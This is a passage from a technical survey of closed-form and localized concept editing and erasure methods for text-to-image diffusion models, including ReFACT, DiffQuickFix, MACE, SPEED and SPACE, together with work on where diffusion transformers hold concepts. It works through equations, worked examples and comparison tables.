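Making the edit in closed form also seems to matter. When Arad and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same MLP matrix with the same contrastive objective and a penalty on weight changes, the model began to lose other concepts. After an edit that gave the Tower of Pisa the appearance of the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced a tower without a couple, and "The Statue of Liberty" produced the Eiffel Tower.

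ReFACT does worse than TIME on small changes to faces. An edit that adds glasses to a celebrity can change the face into someone else's, and editing a different layer helps little or not at all. ReFACT also can't introduce a person the model has never learned. To add a new person, Arad and colleagues first used DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, to teach the model a placeholder word for the face, and then used ReFACT to link the person's role to that word.

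The high scores for related prompts also need qualification. *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that existing edits often fail on paraphrases such as "the American president", and that a prompt naming two edited roles may update only one of them. The paper also criticizes the scoring, which counts an image as a success if CLIP places it closer to the new answer than to the old one, even when it resembles neither.

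ReFACT's key may explain why paraphrases are difficult. The edit stores an association for "States" at the end of one particular phrase, but "the American president" ends in a different word with a different key. The new value appears only to the extent that the two keys overlap. Keys evidently do overlap sometimes, since an edit to "Canada's Prime Minister" carried over to prompts with the abbreviation "PM".

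### DiffQuickFix and the first self-attention layer

Basu and colleagues designed DiffQuickFix to edit the layer that restored the picture in their tracing experiments. The layer's query, key and value matrices determine what each token gathers from itself and the tokens before it. DiffQuickFix changes only the fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which turns the gathered information into the layer's contribution to the token's running state.

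To remove Van Gogh's style, the editor pairs the caption "Van Gogh" with the caption "Painting". Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at the last subject token of the original caption in pair $i$, and $\tilde{k}_i$ the corresponding vector for the replacement. The target is the old output for the replacement, $v_i^* = W_{\text{out}}\tilde{k}_i$. With these inputs and targets for $N$ caption pairs, DiffQuickFix solves TIME's least-squares problem, in which $\lambda$ sets the cost of changing the matrix. Substituting the targets into TIME's solution gives the new matrix:

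$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{k}_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The edit is equivalent to keeping the old matrix and adding a step before it that turns the input for "Gogh" into the input for "Painting". It needs no search or training images and takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that it is about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning methods, with comparable CLIP scores for removing styles and objects.

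They also updated five facts, including the US president and the British monarch. For facts such as the presidency, the CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. These scores are evidently unscaled cosine similarities. In some cases, the model lacked the fact rather than having it wrong. For example, before editing, it drew a random English cricketer when asked for England's Test captain.

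DiffQuickFix can remove several concepts with one solution, because the sums can include pairs for all of them. Basu and colleagues removed the styles of 50 artists at once, and the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. This score can also fall when pictures degrade, and their check on other concepts, which found almost no change, used models with one edited concept each, not the one with 50.

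Some associations survive the edit. After Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the Eiffel Tower still appeared in pictures of Paris. After they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry Night painting" still brought it back, but the misspelling "van gog" did not. Prompts about Paris or Starry Night don't have to contain the edited name, so the altered input may never occur.

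*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) retested DiffQuickFix on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects in which a trained classifier judges the images. After DiffQuickFix erased a style, the classifier failed to find it in 96.4% of images and still recognized other styles in 93.9%. For objects, the figures were 94.0% and 98.4%.

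Nudity was harder to remove. DiffQuickFix cut the share of flagged images on a set of inappropriate prompts from 17.8% to 2.0%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.315 to 0.289. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it emerges from several cues together, such as posture and exposed skin. Their method, HiRM, also changes only the first block of the encoder, but it trains that block to produce a chosen result at the last block. The better of its two versions cut flagged images to 0.7%, with a CLIP score of 0.306 on everyday captions.

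### Two places in one encoder

Gu and colleagues describe ReFACT and DiffQuickFix as inserting the same kind of key-value pair into different components. Both methods succeed in the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where causal tracing found only one state that could restore a picture. DiffQuickFix fails when it edits any self-attention layer after that state, but ReFACT works in MLPs at eleven depths, none of which passed the tracing test.

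The most likely explanation is that the methods choose their targets differently. DiffQuickFix can only make a layer output what it would already have output for "Painting". In a later layer, this replaces one contribution among many, and the running state still carries "Van Gogh" from earlier layers. ReFACT's value is a free vector, which the search adjusts until it produces the desired end-of-text vector. This value may be one that the unedited MLP would never produce, and may be strong enough to override what the running state already holds.

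ReFACT's success in layer 7 therefore shows that a signal inserted there can still control the picture, not that layer 7 stored the president's name. Likewise, DiffQuickFix's failure in later layers shows that replacing one ordinary contribution is too weak there, but those layers could still hold knowledge.

The effects of the first self-attention layer can also be explained without assuming that it stores anything. Its output is added to the word's embedding, which DiffQuickFix does not change. After an edit that replaces "cat" with "dog", the state at that token is the old embedding of "cat" plus an output suited to "dog", yet the image no longer shows a cat. In causal tracing, a clean output from this layer restores the image even though the embedding is still noisy. Both results would follow if the layer's output outweighs the embedding. The word would then enter the encoder at full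 strength through this layer, and editing the layer would give every later layer a different word to process.

Images generated from the encoder's intermediate layers support the idea that the later layers contribute something. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) took the token vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalization step, and used the image network to generate images from the result. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly came out right only in the top layers. Details of famous faces also appeared late. Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, and they contrast this with work, including ReFACT, that places knowledge in specific layers.

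This evidence is ambiguous because the image network learned to use only the encoder's final output. A blurry dik-dik from layer 8 might mean that the information is missing or that it is present in a form the network can't use. Retrieval also looked less gradual in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, where the first meaningful picture was usually close to the final animal and later layers mainly refined it.

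A direct test would swap the two methods' ways of choosing a target. The choice of target would explain the disagreement if DiffQuickFix worked in later self-attention layers with a value found by search, and ReFACT failed in layer 7 with a value copied from "Joe Biden". Lee and colleagues ran a partly similar test with HiRM, always editing the first block but varying the layer where they set the target. Targets set in early layers erased concepts more strongly but damaged other pictures, while targets set in the last layers gave a better balance.

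### Why the direction of attention matters

All of these edits rely on the last subject token, and CLIP's one-way attention makes that a good choice. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th token of a prompt and $h_i$ its vector at any layer of the encoder. In CLIP,

$$h_i = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the vectors for "house" and "style" are the same whatever artist follows, so they need no edit. Information about the name reaches any later tokens only through attention, so an edit inside the encoder at "Gogh" can also change their vectors. ReFACT relies on this when it makes an edit at "States" and measures the result at the end of the text.

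DeepFloyd's T5 encoder has two-way attention, which gives

$$h_i = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \quad \text{for every token } i \text{ of a prompt with } n \text{ tokens.}$$

After the first layer, "house" and "style" may already carry information about Van Gogh, and so may any words after the name. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* illustrates this with attention maps from T5's last layer, where earlier words of this prompt place substantial weight on later ones. Mapping only "Gogh" to "painting" leaves the information in the other tokens. Mapping every token might remove it, but would also overwrite the representation of "house". The last subject token may also not be the most important one, as Kaplan, Toker and colleagues found for "pelican" in FLUX.

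Basu, Rezaei and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why LocoEdit fails in DeepFloyd. An edit inside T5 would face the same difficulty, because the other words have already attended to the name by the time the first attention layer produces its output at "Gogh". ReFACT would also need a new objective, since T5's training doesn't make the end-of-text token a summary that matches an image.

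Models that combine CLIP and T5 are harder to change by editing CLIP alone. FLUX encodes prompts with both, and Lee and colleagues tested it by replacing only its CLIP encoder with an edited one. DiffQuickFix's nudity edit lowered the share of flagged images on the inappropriate prompts only from 4.49% to 4.44%. HiRM's edit lowered it to 3.23% with the same unedited T5 encoder, so T5 can't be the only reason DiffQuickFix did so poorly.

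## How can many concepts be edited without damaging the rest?

Edits interfere because prompts share directions in embedding space. When a closed-form edit of cross-attention changes the output for a vector $c$, it also changes the output for every vector that overlaps with $c$, and these changes add up over many edits. This is why the edit for software developers in Orgad and colleagues' test also changed images of CEOs, and why UCE ruined ordinary pictures once between 100 and 500 artists had been erased.

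Matrix size also limits editing. Token vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 components, so a key or value matrix can meet at most 768 independent conditions exactly. UCE still handled 1,000 artists, changing 100 and preserving 900, so the total number of conditions is not decisive. The unedited matrix already meets every condition to preserve a concept, so conflicts arise only from the changes and depend on how much their vectors overlap with those of other concepts.

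### One adapter per concept

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) erased up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by treating each one separately and merging the results. They began by observing that a prompt carries traces of a concept outside the concept's name. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end-of-text token, the model still drew a puppy.

MACE therefore begins with the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, it maps the keys and values of the other words to those the same words have when "sky" replaces "airplane". It leaves "airplane" itself alone at this stage. Write $e_i$ for the vector of a surrounding word, $e_i^g$ for its vector in the altered prompt and $p_j$ for a vector to preserve. The new matrix $W'$ minimizes

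$$\sum_i \|W'e_i - We_i^g\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \|W'p_j - Wp_j\|^2.$$

This is UCE's objective with a weight on preservation. By default, the preserved vectors come from a large set of captions for everyday photographs, much as ROME estimates its covariance from Wikipedia.

MACE then trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each concept, a correction $\Delta W_i$ that is the product of two thin matrices. The training uses eight generated images of the concept and a second model that outlines the concept in each image. Over 50 training steps, it reduces the attention that image locations inside the outline give to the concept's name. It concentrates on late denoising steps because the early ones form only a vague face, and changing them for Bill Clinton could also affect Bill Murray.

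The last step merges the adapters with another least-squares problem. For each concept, the final matrix $W^*$ should treat the associated vectors $e_{ij}$ as that concept's adapter would:

$$\min_{W^*} \sum_i \sum_j \|W^*e_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)e_{ij}\|^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \|W^*p_j - Wp_j\|^2.$$

MACE is thus partly a closed-form edit and partly ordinary training.

Lu and colleagues measured what each part contributes by erasing 100 celebrities and keeping 100 others, with an automatic detector to recognize the faces:

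| Version of MACE | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, merged by weighted average | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Same, with training on late steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters erased nearly all the celebrities, including most of those it should have kept. Combining them by least squares instead repaired about half of that damage, and concentrating the training on late steps repaired most of the rest. The combined score for erasing and keeping still fell as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, which Lu and colleagues see as a possible obstacle to erasing thousands.

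They also erased 100 artists while preserving 100 others. UCE's CLIP score on everyday captions dropped to 19.2, from 31.3 for the unedited model. In the UCE paper's own test, which preserved 900 artists, erasing 100 lowered the score only to 30.1. UCE may therefore need a long preservation list even to protect subjects that are not on it, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Protecting a list exactly

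UCE trades changes against preservation, so a listed concept can still move. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, ruled this out by allowing only changes that have no effect on the list. Put the vectors of the retained concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_0$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions at right angles to all of them (the null space). Any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the retained outputs as they were, because $\Delta P C_0 = 0$. With the concepts to erase in $C_1$ and their replacements in $C_*$, SPEED minimizes

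$$\|(W + \Delta P)C_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2.$$

For a single concept $c$ with target $v^*$, the solution is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,(Pc)^\top}{1 + \|Pc\|^2}.$$

This is UCE's single-concept formula with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. SPEED completely removes the update along the protected directions, whereas UCE only shrinks it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression without the 1 in the denominator, so the edit reaches its target exactly, as in ROME.

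The 2 × 2 example shows the cost. The matrix is the identity, the edit should send $c = (1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and $n = (0.8, 0.6)$ should stay where it is. The direction at right angles to $n$ is $(0.6, -0.8)$, which gives $Pc = (0.36, -0.48)$ with squared length 0.36. Without a regularizer,

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.33 \\ 1 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $c$ goes to exactly $(0, 1)$ and $n$ does not move. But protecting $n$ more strictly has done more damage to an unlisted concept, the vector $(0, 1)$, which ends up at $(1.33, -0.33)$. UCE's edit, with $n$ on the list, sent that vector to $(0.84, 0.16)$, and TIME's edit left it unchanged.

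This gets worse when $c$ lies almost inside the space that the list spans. Without the regularizer, the edit changes the output for an unlisted vector $q$ by $(Pc \cdot q)/\|Pc\|^2$ times $v^* - Wc$, and this multiplier can become very large because $Pc$ is tiny. If $c$ lies entirely inside the space, no edit is possible.

Li and colleagues justify their method with a claimed proof that UCE's error on listed concepts always stays above some positive bound, but the error is zero when there is one edited vector and one listed vector at right angles to it. Zhang and colleagues state the problem more carefully. Let $N$ be the matrix that UCE inverts. For an edited vector $c$ and a listed vector $p$, let $\lambda$ be the ratio of $c^\top N^{-1}p$ to $c^\top N^{-1}c$. If $\lambda$ is positive, a single edit moves the output for $p$ at least $\lambda$ times as far as the output for $c$. In the example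 with UCE's regularizer of 0.1, the ratio for $n$ is 17%.

### Choosing what goes on the list

Exact protection becomes harder as the list of protected concepts grows. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the null space has $768 - \operatorname{rank}(C_0)$ dimensions, and Li and colleagues used lists of 1,352 fictional characters and 1,734 artists. If the vectors for lists this long are in general position, their rank is 768 and the null space has zero dimensions. SPEED therefore also allows edits along directions in which the protected vectors have only small components, so the protection is no longer exact.

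SPEED shortens the list by first computing the edit without any protection, then dropping the concepts that this edit would move less than average. It then adds copies of the remaining vectors, shifted slightly in the directions that change $W$'s output least. A separate constraint fixes the outputs for the start-of-text token and the empty prompt, which are used to generate every picture.

These choices mattered more than the null space itself. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh and compared pictures in the styles of four other artists before and after the edit. The average FID, where lower means less change, was 50.4 with the basic null-space method and 44.5 with UCE, so the stricter protection did worse. Fixing the two special vectors lowered SPEED's figure to 48.2, trimming the list lowered it to 38.0, and the altered copies lowered it to 29.4.

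Zhang and colleagues reduce the damage by choosing a different replacement. UCE might send an artist's name to "art", whatever the distance between the two. Their method projects the erased vector onto a subspace of safe concepts and uses the result $c^*$ as the replacement:

$$c^* = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top c.$$

The columns of $S$ are the safe concepts' vectors, and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when those vectors are linearly dependent. Projecting onto the safe subspace generally makes the required change smaller. In the example, if the safe subspace is the line through $n$, the replacement is $(0.64, 0.48)$. The unlisted vector $(0, 1)$ then goes to $(0.48, 0.36)$, less than half as far from its starting point as before. However, $c$ now produces a weaker copy of $n$ instead of an output the editor picked. That may be fine for erasing a style, but it would not help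 someone who wants to update the name of a president.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues used double projections to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. A classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 85.9% to 0.8% on average, compared with 7.8% after UCE. Much of UCE's remaining accuracy came from golf balls, which the classifier still recognized 56% of the time. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points with double projections and 6.7 with UCE. In FLUX, where they edited the embedding layers, accuracy on the erased objects was 1.0% with double projections and 23.9% with UCE, while accuracy on the other objects fell by 0.6 and 2.2 points respectively. Each edited model had only one concept erased, so these results show how well the method protects other concepts after a single erasure, but not after many.

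They also explain why other objects lost any accuracy. The text encoder mixes information about a word's position into its vector, and self-attention adds information from other words, so the vector for "church" in an actual prompt differs from the one on the list. The mathematical guarantee covers only the listed vectors and combinations of them, not every prompt that mentions a church.

### Rotating instead of adding

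All the edits so far add something to the old matrix. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that $W' = QW$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. This rotates or reflects all the outputs together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them.

The idea is based on a small experiment with pictures of cats. Halving the key and value matrices made little difference to the cat, while applying one rotation to the whole matrix changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately ruined the image. This suggests that the directions of the outputs matter more than their lengths, but one concept is weak evidence for a general rule.

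Let $A = [WC_1, WC_0]$ contain the old outputs of the erased and retained concepts, and let $B = [WC_*, WC_0]$ contain the wanted outputs. Minimizing $\|QA - B\|^2$ over orthogonal matrices $Q$ is the Procrustes problem. Its solution is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$.

In the 2 × 2 example, no orthogonal matrix $Q$ can meet both conditions. The vectors $c$ and $n$ have a dot product of 0.8, but the target $(0, 1)$ and $n$ have a dot product of 0.6, and $Q$ cannot change dot products. The best compromise sends $c$ to $(0.14, 0.99)$ and $n$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$. The unlisted vector $(0, 1)$ is still badly damaged, since it goes to $(0.99, -0.14)$, but its length remains 1, whereas the null-space edit stretched it to 1.37.

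Matching many erased concepts to individual replacements creates more conflicts of this kind. Sun and colleagues therefore work with whole subspaces. Let $R$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the erased concepts' outputs, and $R_*$ the projection onto the space spanned by the replacements' outputs. The objective becomes

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\; -\|QR - (I - R_*)\|^2 + \|QWC_0 - WC_0\|^2.$$

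The first term pushes the erased group away from directions that the replacements do not use, without specifying where each name should go. The second term still protects each retained concept individually, and also includes vectors from a large set of everyday captions.

When Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, the version of their method that matched individual concepts left 7.6% of the erased faces recognizable and kept 91.4% of the others. SPEED did better on both counts, with 5.2% and 92.7%, and the subspace version did best, with 3.4% and 94.4%. The method's lead over SPEED therefore depends on the subspace objective, since rotation alone did not produce it. The researchers acknowledge that the output may land between concepts rather than on the chosen replacement, which makes the method less suitable for precise edits.

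### Which numbers can be compared

Three of the papers erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, keep 100 others and use the same face detector. Each cell gives the share of erased celebrities still recognized, followed by the share of retained ones:

| Method | Lu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% / 93.9% | 90.2% / 89.7% | 99.2% / 97.5% |
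| UCE | – | 0.0% / 20.9% | 58.7% / 76.8% |
| MACE | 4.3% / 84.6% | 4.8% / 80.2% | 8.0% / 91.6% |
| SPEED | – | 5.9% / 85.5% | 5.2% / 92.7% |
| Orthogonal edit | – | – | 3.4% / 94.4% |

The columns can't be merged, although the tests look similar, because the unedited model scores differently in each and UCE fails in opposite ways. In the test by Li and colleagues, UCE left the model unable to draw much of anything, and its CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5. In the test by Sun and colleagues, UCE left more than half of the erased celebrities recognizable. Different weights on the erasing and preserving terms could cause this difference, but neither paper explains it.

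The methods can be compared fairly within a column, and SPEED keeps more of the other celebrities than MACE in both tests that include them. Li and colleagues report that SPEED takes 5 seconds for 100 celebrities, compared with about 29 minutes for MACE, although Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes preparing its list.

The celebrities that Li and colleagues used to test retention are the same ones on SPEED's protection list, so everyday captions are a better check on how the edit affects everything else. As the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, pictures generated from those captions still matched them about as well, with little change in CLIP score. But the pictures drifted further from the original model's output, and the FID between pictures from before and after the edit rose from 30.0 to 45.0.

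### Sparse matrices for a larger model

Stable Diffusion XL has the opposite problem, because closed-form edits that damage a smaller model may barely erase anything there. Novello and Tonello found that after SPEED had erased Van Gogh, CLIP still detected the style in 92% of pictures. Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every matrix entry to UCE's objective:

$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|.$$

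The absolute values rule out a one-step solution. SPACE instead repeats two operations, usually 1,000 times. It takes a small step that lowers UCE's objective, then moves every entry toward zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$ and sets any entry smaller than that to zero:

$$x \mapsto \operatorname{sign}(x)\max(|x| - \alpha,\, 0).$$

Each operation has an explicit formula, so editing doesn't require running the image generator or training it on pictures. Between 80% and 90% of the entries become zero, and the edited matrices take 188 megabytes to store instead of 630.

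The penalty applies to the whole new matrix rather than to its difference from the old one. It therefore removes entries unrelated to the erased artist, which may be why erasing Van Gogh also harmed Picasso's style so much. A penalty on the difference would produce a sparse edit, leaving most of the original matrix intact.

Erasing more artists did not always do more harm to other styles. After SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, CLIP recognized Picasso's style in 92% of pictures, compared with 58% after it erased Van Gogh alone. Novello and Tonello set the strength of the penalty separately for each experiment, which may explain the difference. They tested a few styles at a time in Stable Diffusion XL, so their results are weak evidence of how well SPACE would erase 100 celebrities in version 1.4.

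### When requests arrive one at a time

Someone who runs an image generator may not know every concept to remove in advance. Kumar and colleagues tested this situation in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. They removed up to ten concepts, either together or one after another, and scored each model by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{UA} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{IRA} + \text{CRA})\right).$$

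UA is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer finds the removed concept. IRA is the classifier's accuracy on retained concepts of the same kind as the removed one, and CRA is its accuracy on retained concepts of the other kind. After an object is removed, for example, IRA is measured on other objects and CRA on artistic styles.

The scores of UCE and LocoEdit fell sharply when they removed concepts one after another. As the number of removed objects rose to ten, LocoEdit lost more than 30 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the larger Infinity model, and both methods lost about 15 to 20 points in FLUX. They did better when they removed all the concepts in one calculation, though their scores still declined as the number of concepts grew. Styles showed the same pattern.

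Running UCE sequentially explains much of this. Each edit starts from the matrix left by the previous one, so the preservation term protects the current outputs, including any errors. If the $k$-th edit changes the matrix by $\Delta W_k$, the output for a retained concept $n$ drifts by $\sum_k \Delta W_k n$, and nothing in the objective corrects this drift. A later edit can also partly undo an earlier one unless the earlier concept is added to the preservation list.

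An operator who keeps the original weights can avoid this by solving for all the requests again whenever a new one arrives. That takes seconds with a closed-form edit and leaves only the smaller loss from removing many concepts together. Null-space edits should also accumulate less damage, because if every $\Delta W_k n$ is zero, their sum is too. This is a prediction, since Kumar and colleagues did not test SPEED or double projections.

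A method called BLOCK replaces the layer that carries text into the image network with a trained substitute whose features can be redirected individually. The order of removal makes no difference, because ten separate requests redirect the same features as one joint request. For objects, BLOCK still scored above 70% after ten removals in all four models.

Other recent methods avoid putting every edit into one fixed matrix. *HyperErase* (2026) trains a network that produces a separate adapter for each prompt. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives each concept its own projection and multiplies together only those that a prompt calls for. It treats these projections as free of interference because each acts in its own subspace, but they can interfere where subspaces overlap, as those for the names of similar artists may well do. In *Erasing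 Without Collateral Damage*, Upman and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged. They instead remove a direction from the value vectors during generation, and compute it so as to spare directions that retained concepts use. But, as Kumar and colleagues stress, anyone who has the model's weights can run it without this kind of intervention.

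## Where do diffusion transformers and autoregressive generators hold concepts?

The location varies with the model and the concept. In Stable Diffusion 3, one of the 24 attention layers largely determines which word appears on a sign. In PixArt, giving a neutral prompt to four of the 28 blocks removes most artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's requires about twelve. Infinity builds pictures from coarse to fine, and concepts seem to enter mainly at the coarse scales. Researchers found the Stable Diffusion 3 layer by changing one layer at a time and looking at the resulting picture. For PixArt and Infinity, they used attention scores to find the locations, then checked them with interventions.

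### The text input is no longer fixed

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. A stack of similar blocks, each with attention and an MLP, then predicts how to remove the noise. PixArt-α and SANA use cross-attention, and every block receives the same token vectors from the text encoder. Prompt swaps work in these two models as they did in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

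FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are different. As Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain in *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1 begins with 19 double-stream blocks, which keep text tokens and image tokens in separate streams with separate weights. The streams meet in joint attention, where every token can attend to every other token, whether text or image. The block then updates both streams. If $c^{\ell}$ stands for the text vectors that enter block $\ell$, and $\varphi^{\ell}$ for the image vectors, then at time step $t$

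$$c^{\ell+1} = c^{\ell} + F_\ell(c^{\ell}, \varphi^{\ell}, t),$$

where $F_\ell$ is everything the block adds to the text. In Stable Diffusion 1, the vector for "Gogh" was the same in every cross-attention layer, at every step and for every picture. In FLUX it depends on all three.

This undermines closed-form edits such as TIME. In the tenth block of FLUX, there is no single vector for "Gogh" to put into the equation, so an editor would have to collect samples from many runs. The vectors are fixed only at the network's input, which may be why the double-projection edits of FLUX changed its embedding layers. FLUX also summarizes the prompt in one CLIP vector, which, together with the time step, scales and shifts the activations in every block. Changing the text tokens alone may therefore not remove every trace of a name.

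Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, study models that use the same weights for text and image tokens. Z-Image Turbo, with 6 billion parameters, puts both kinds of token into a single sequence and multiplies them by the same query, key and value matrices. The last 38 blocks of FLUX also process both together. In such a block, an edit meant for the word "Gogh" also changes how the model processes every patch of the picture.

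### Swapping a prompt that keeps changing

The usual prompt swap feeds the text encoder's output directly to a few layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, a middle layer would then receive raw vectors instead of the ones it normally gets, which earlier layers have already altered. Staniszewski and colleagues solved this by running the model twice. They first generated a picture from the new prompt and saved the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the text. Then they generated a picture from the original prompt, replacing one layer's text keys and values with the saved ones.

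*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) also uses two passes for FLUX, one with the original prompt and one with a neutral version. In the chosen blocks of the original pass, the method replaces the text stream's input with the corresponding input from the neutral pass.

The keys and values swapped in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net depend only on the prompt, so they carry no information about the other run's image. Both methods lose this safeguard because in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens have already attended to the other run's image tokens. A copied vector may therefore carry information about that image. Restoring whole U-Net layers causes a more severe form of this problem.

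In the FLUX swap, replacing a block's text input also changes the text that the block passes on. Unless the original text is restored afterwards, later blocks also receive neutral text, so swapping two blocks may amount to swapping many. Overwriting only keys and values largely avoids this, because the text stream keeps its own running state.

Staniszewski and colleagues tested each layer of Stable Diffusion 3 in turn, and only layer 10 responded strongly. The parameters involved make up 0.23% of the model. As with DeepFloyd, they gave this layer a prompt with a different word and a different scene. Character overlap between the text in the picture and the old word fell from 0.544 to 0.276, while overlap with the new word rose from 0.231 to 0.304. The picture's match with the original scene hardly changed, so the copied vectors seem to have carried over little of the other picture. Changing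 the prompt at this layer removed the old word more reliably than it added the new one, although overlap with the new word reached 0.68 on simple prompts of the form "A sign that says".

In another experiment, Staniszewski and colleagues showed that layer 10 controls which letters appear on a sign, but the meaning of the words also affects the picture through other layers. They generated pictures of a man with a strong expression holding an abusive sign. When they replaced the abuse with milder words in the prompt for every layer, the faces became less angry and more neutral. When they replaced it only in layer 10, the faces stayed about as emotional as before.

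### Ranking blocks by attention

Testing blocks one by one takes a long time in FLUX, which has 57. Zarei and colleagues instead rank the blocks with a score from ordinary generation, and use the prompt swap only to check the top of the ranking. For text token $j$ and image token $i$ in one block, the score is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\|.$$

Here $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to the text token, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. The sum is the vector that the word adds to that image patch, and the score is the vector's length. Zarei and colleagues average the score over all patches, several prompts and several random seeds, then select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages.

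The score is more informative than attention weights alone, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute very little. But it measures only the size of the addition, so a large vector scores highly even if later blocks cancel it out, and a block that adds large vectors for every word will rank near the top for every concept. Any causal claim therefore has to rest on the swap.

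The test set covers 1,108 artists' styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 unsafe subjects, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals. Each prompt has a neutral version, so "the Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert". The evaluation uses CLIP, a visual question-answering model and a measure of artistic style to check whether the concept still appears in the image.

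Zarei and colleagues report that knowledge is concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt. They select the top 40% of blocks for every concept and chart how often each block is selected, which shows how much the selections overlap across concepts. The same blocks keep recurring in SANA, which suggests that most concepts enter the image through them. The chart can't show that any one concept needs fewer blocks, because the number is fixed in advance.

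In PixArt, swapping neutral text into the top four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Patrick Caulfield's flat, simple style needed few blocks, Picasso's needed six to eight, and Van Gogh's needed about twelve. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the resulting groups of artists, and its output was that abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones needed more. That is plausible, but a language model asked for a pattern among famous names will probably produce one. LocoGen's window for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 had only two layers, but LocoGen used a different score and threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that style is more spread out in PixArt.

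In FLUX, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities disappeared after fewer swaps than animals did. For copyrighted characters, two blocks were enough to lower the CLIP score noticeably. These concepts might really be concentrated in a few blocks, or the neutral text might have carried over into later blocks.

How good is the ranking? For PixArt styles, Zarei and colleagues compared their top six blocks with the best result from every window of six adjacent blocks:

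| Blocks swapped in PixArt | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in style score |
|---|---|---|
| Best window from exhaustive search | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Six highest attention scores | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking gets about 85% of the effect with a fraction of the computing. But the search considered only adjacent blocks, so a better set of six may exist. The comparison also leaves out random sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from choosing well and how much from swapping any six of the 28 blocks. The method doesn't determine how many blocks a concept needs, and finding that number still requires running swaps and scoring the pictures.

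### Coarse scales in autoregressive generators

Infinity doesn't remove noise at all. It first predicts a very small grid of image tokens, then a finer grid of corrections, and so on through ten scales for a 512 × 512 picture. With $r_s$ for the grid at scale $s$ and $y$ for the prompt, the probability of a picture is

$$p(r \mid y) = \prod_{s=1}^{10} p(r_s \mid r_1, \dots, r_{s-1},\, y).$$

The model predicts all tokens of one scale at once, and each scale builds on the coarser ones. The prompt enters through cross-attention, so a direct swap is possible again.

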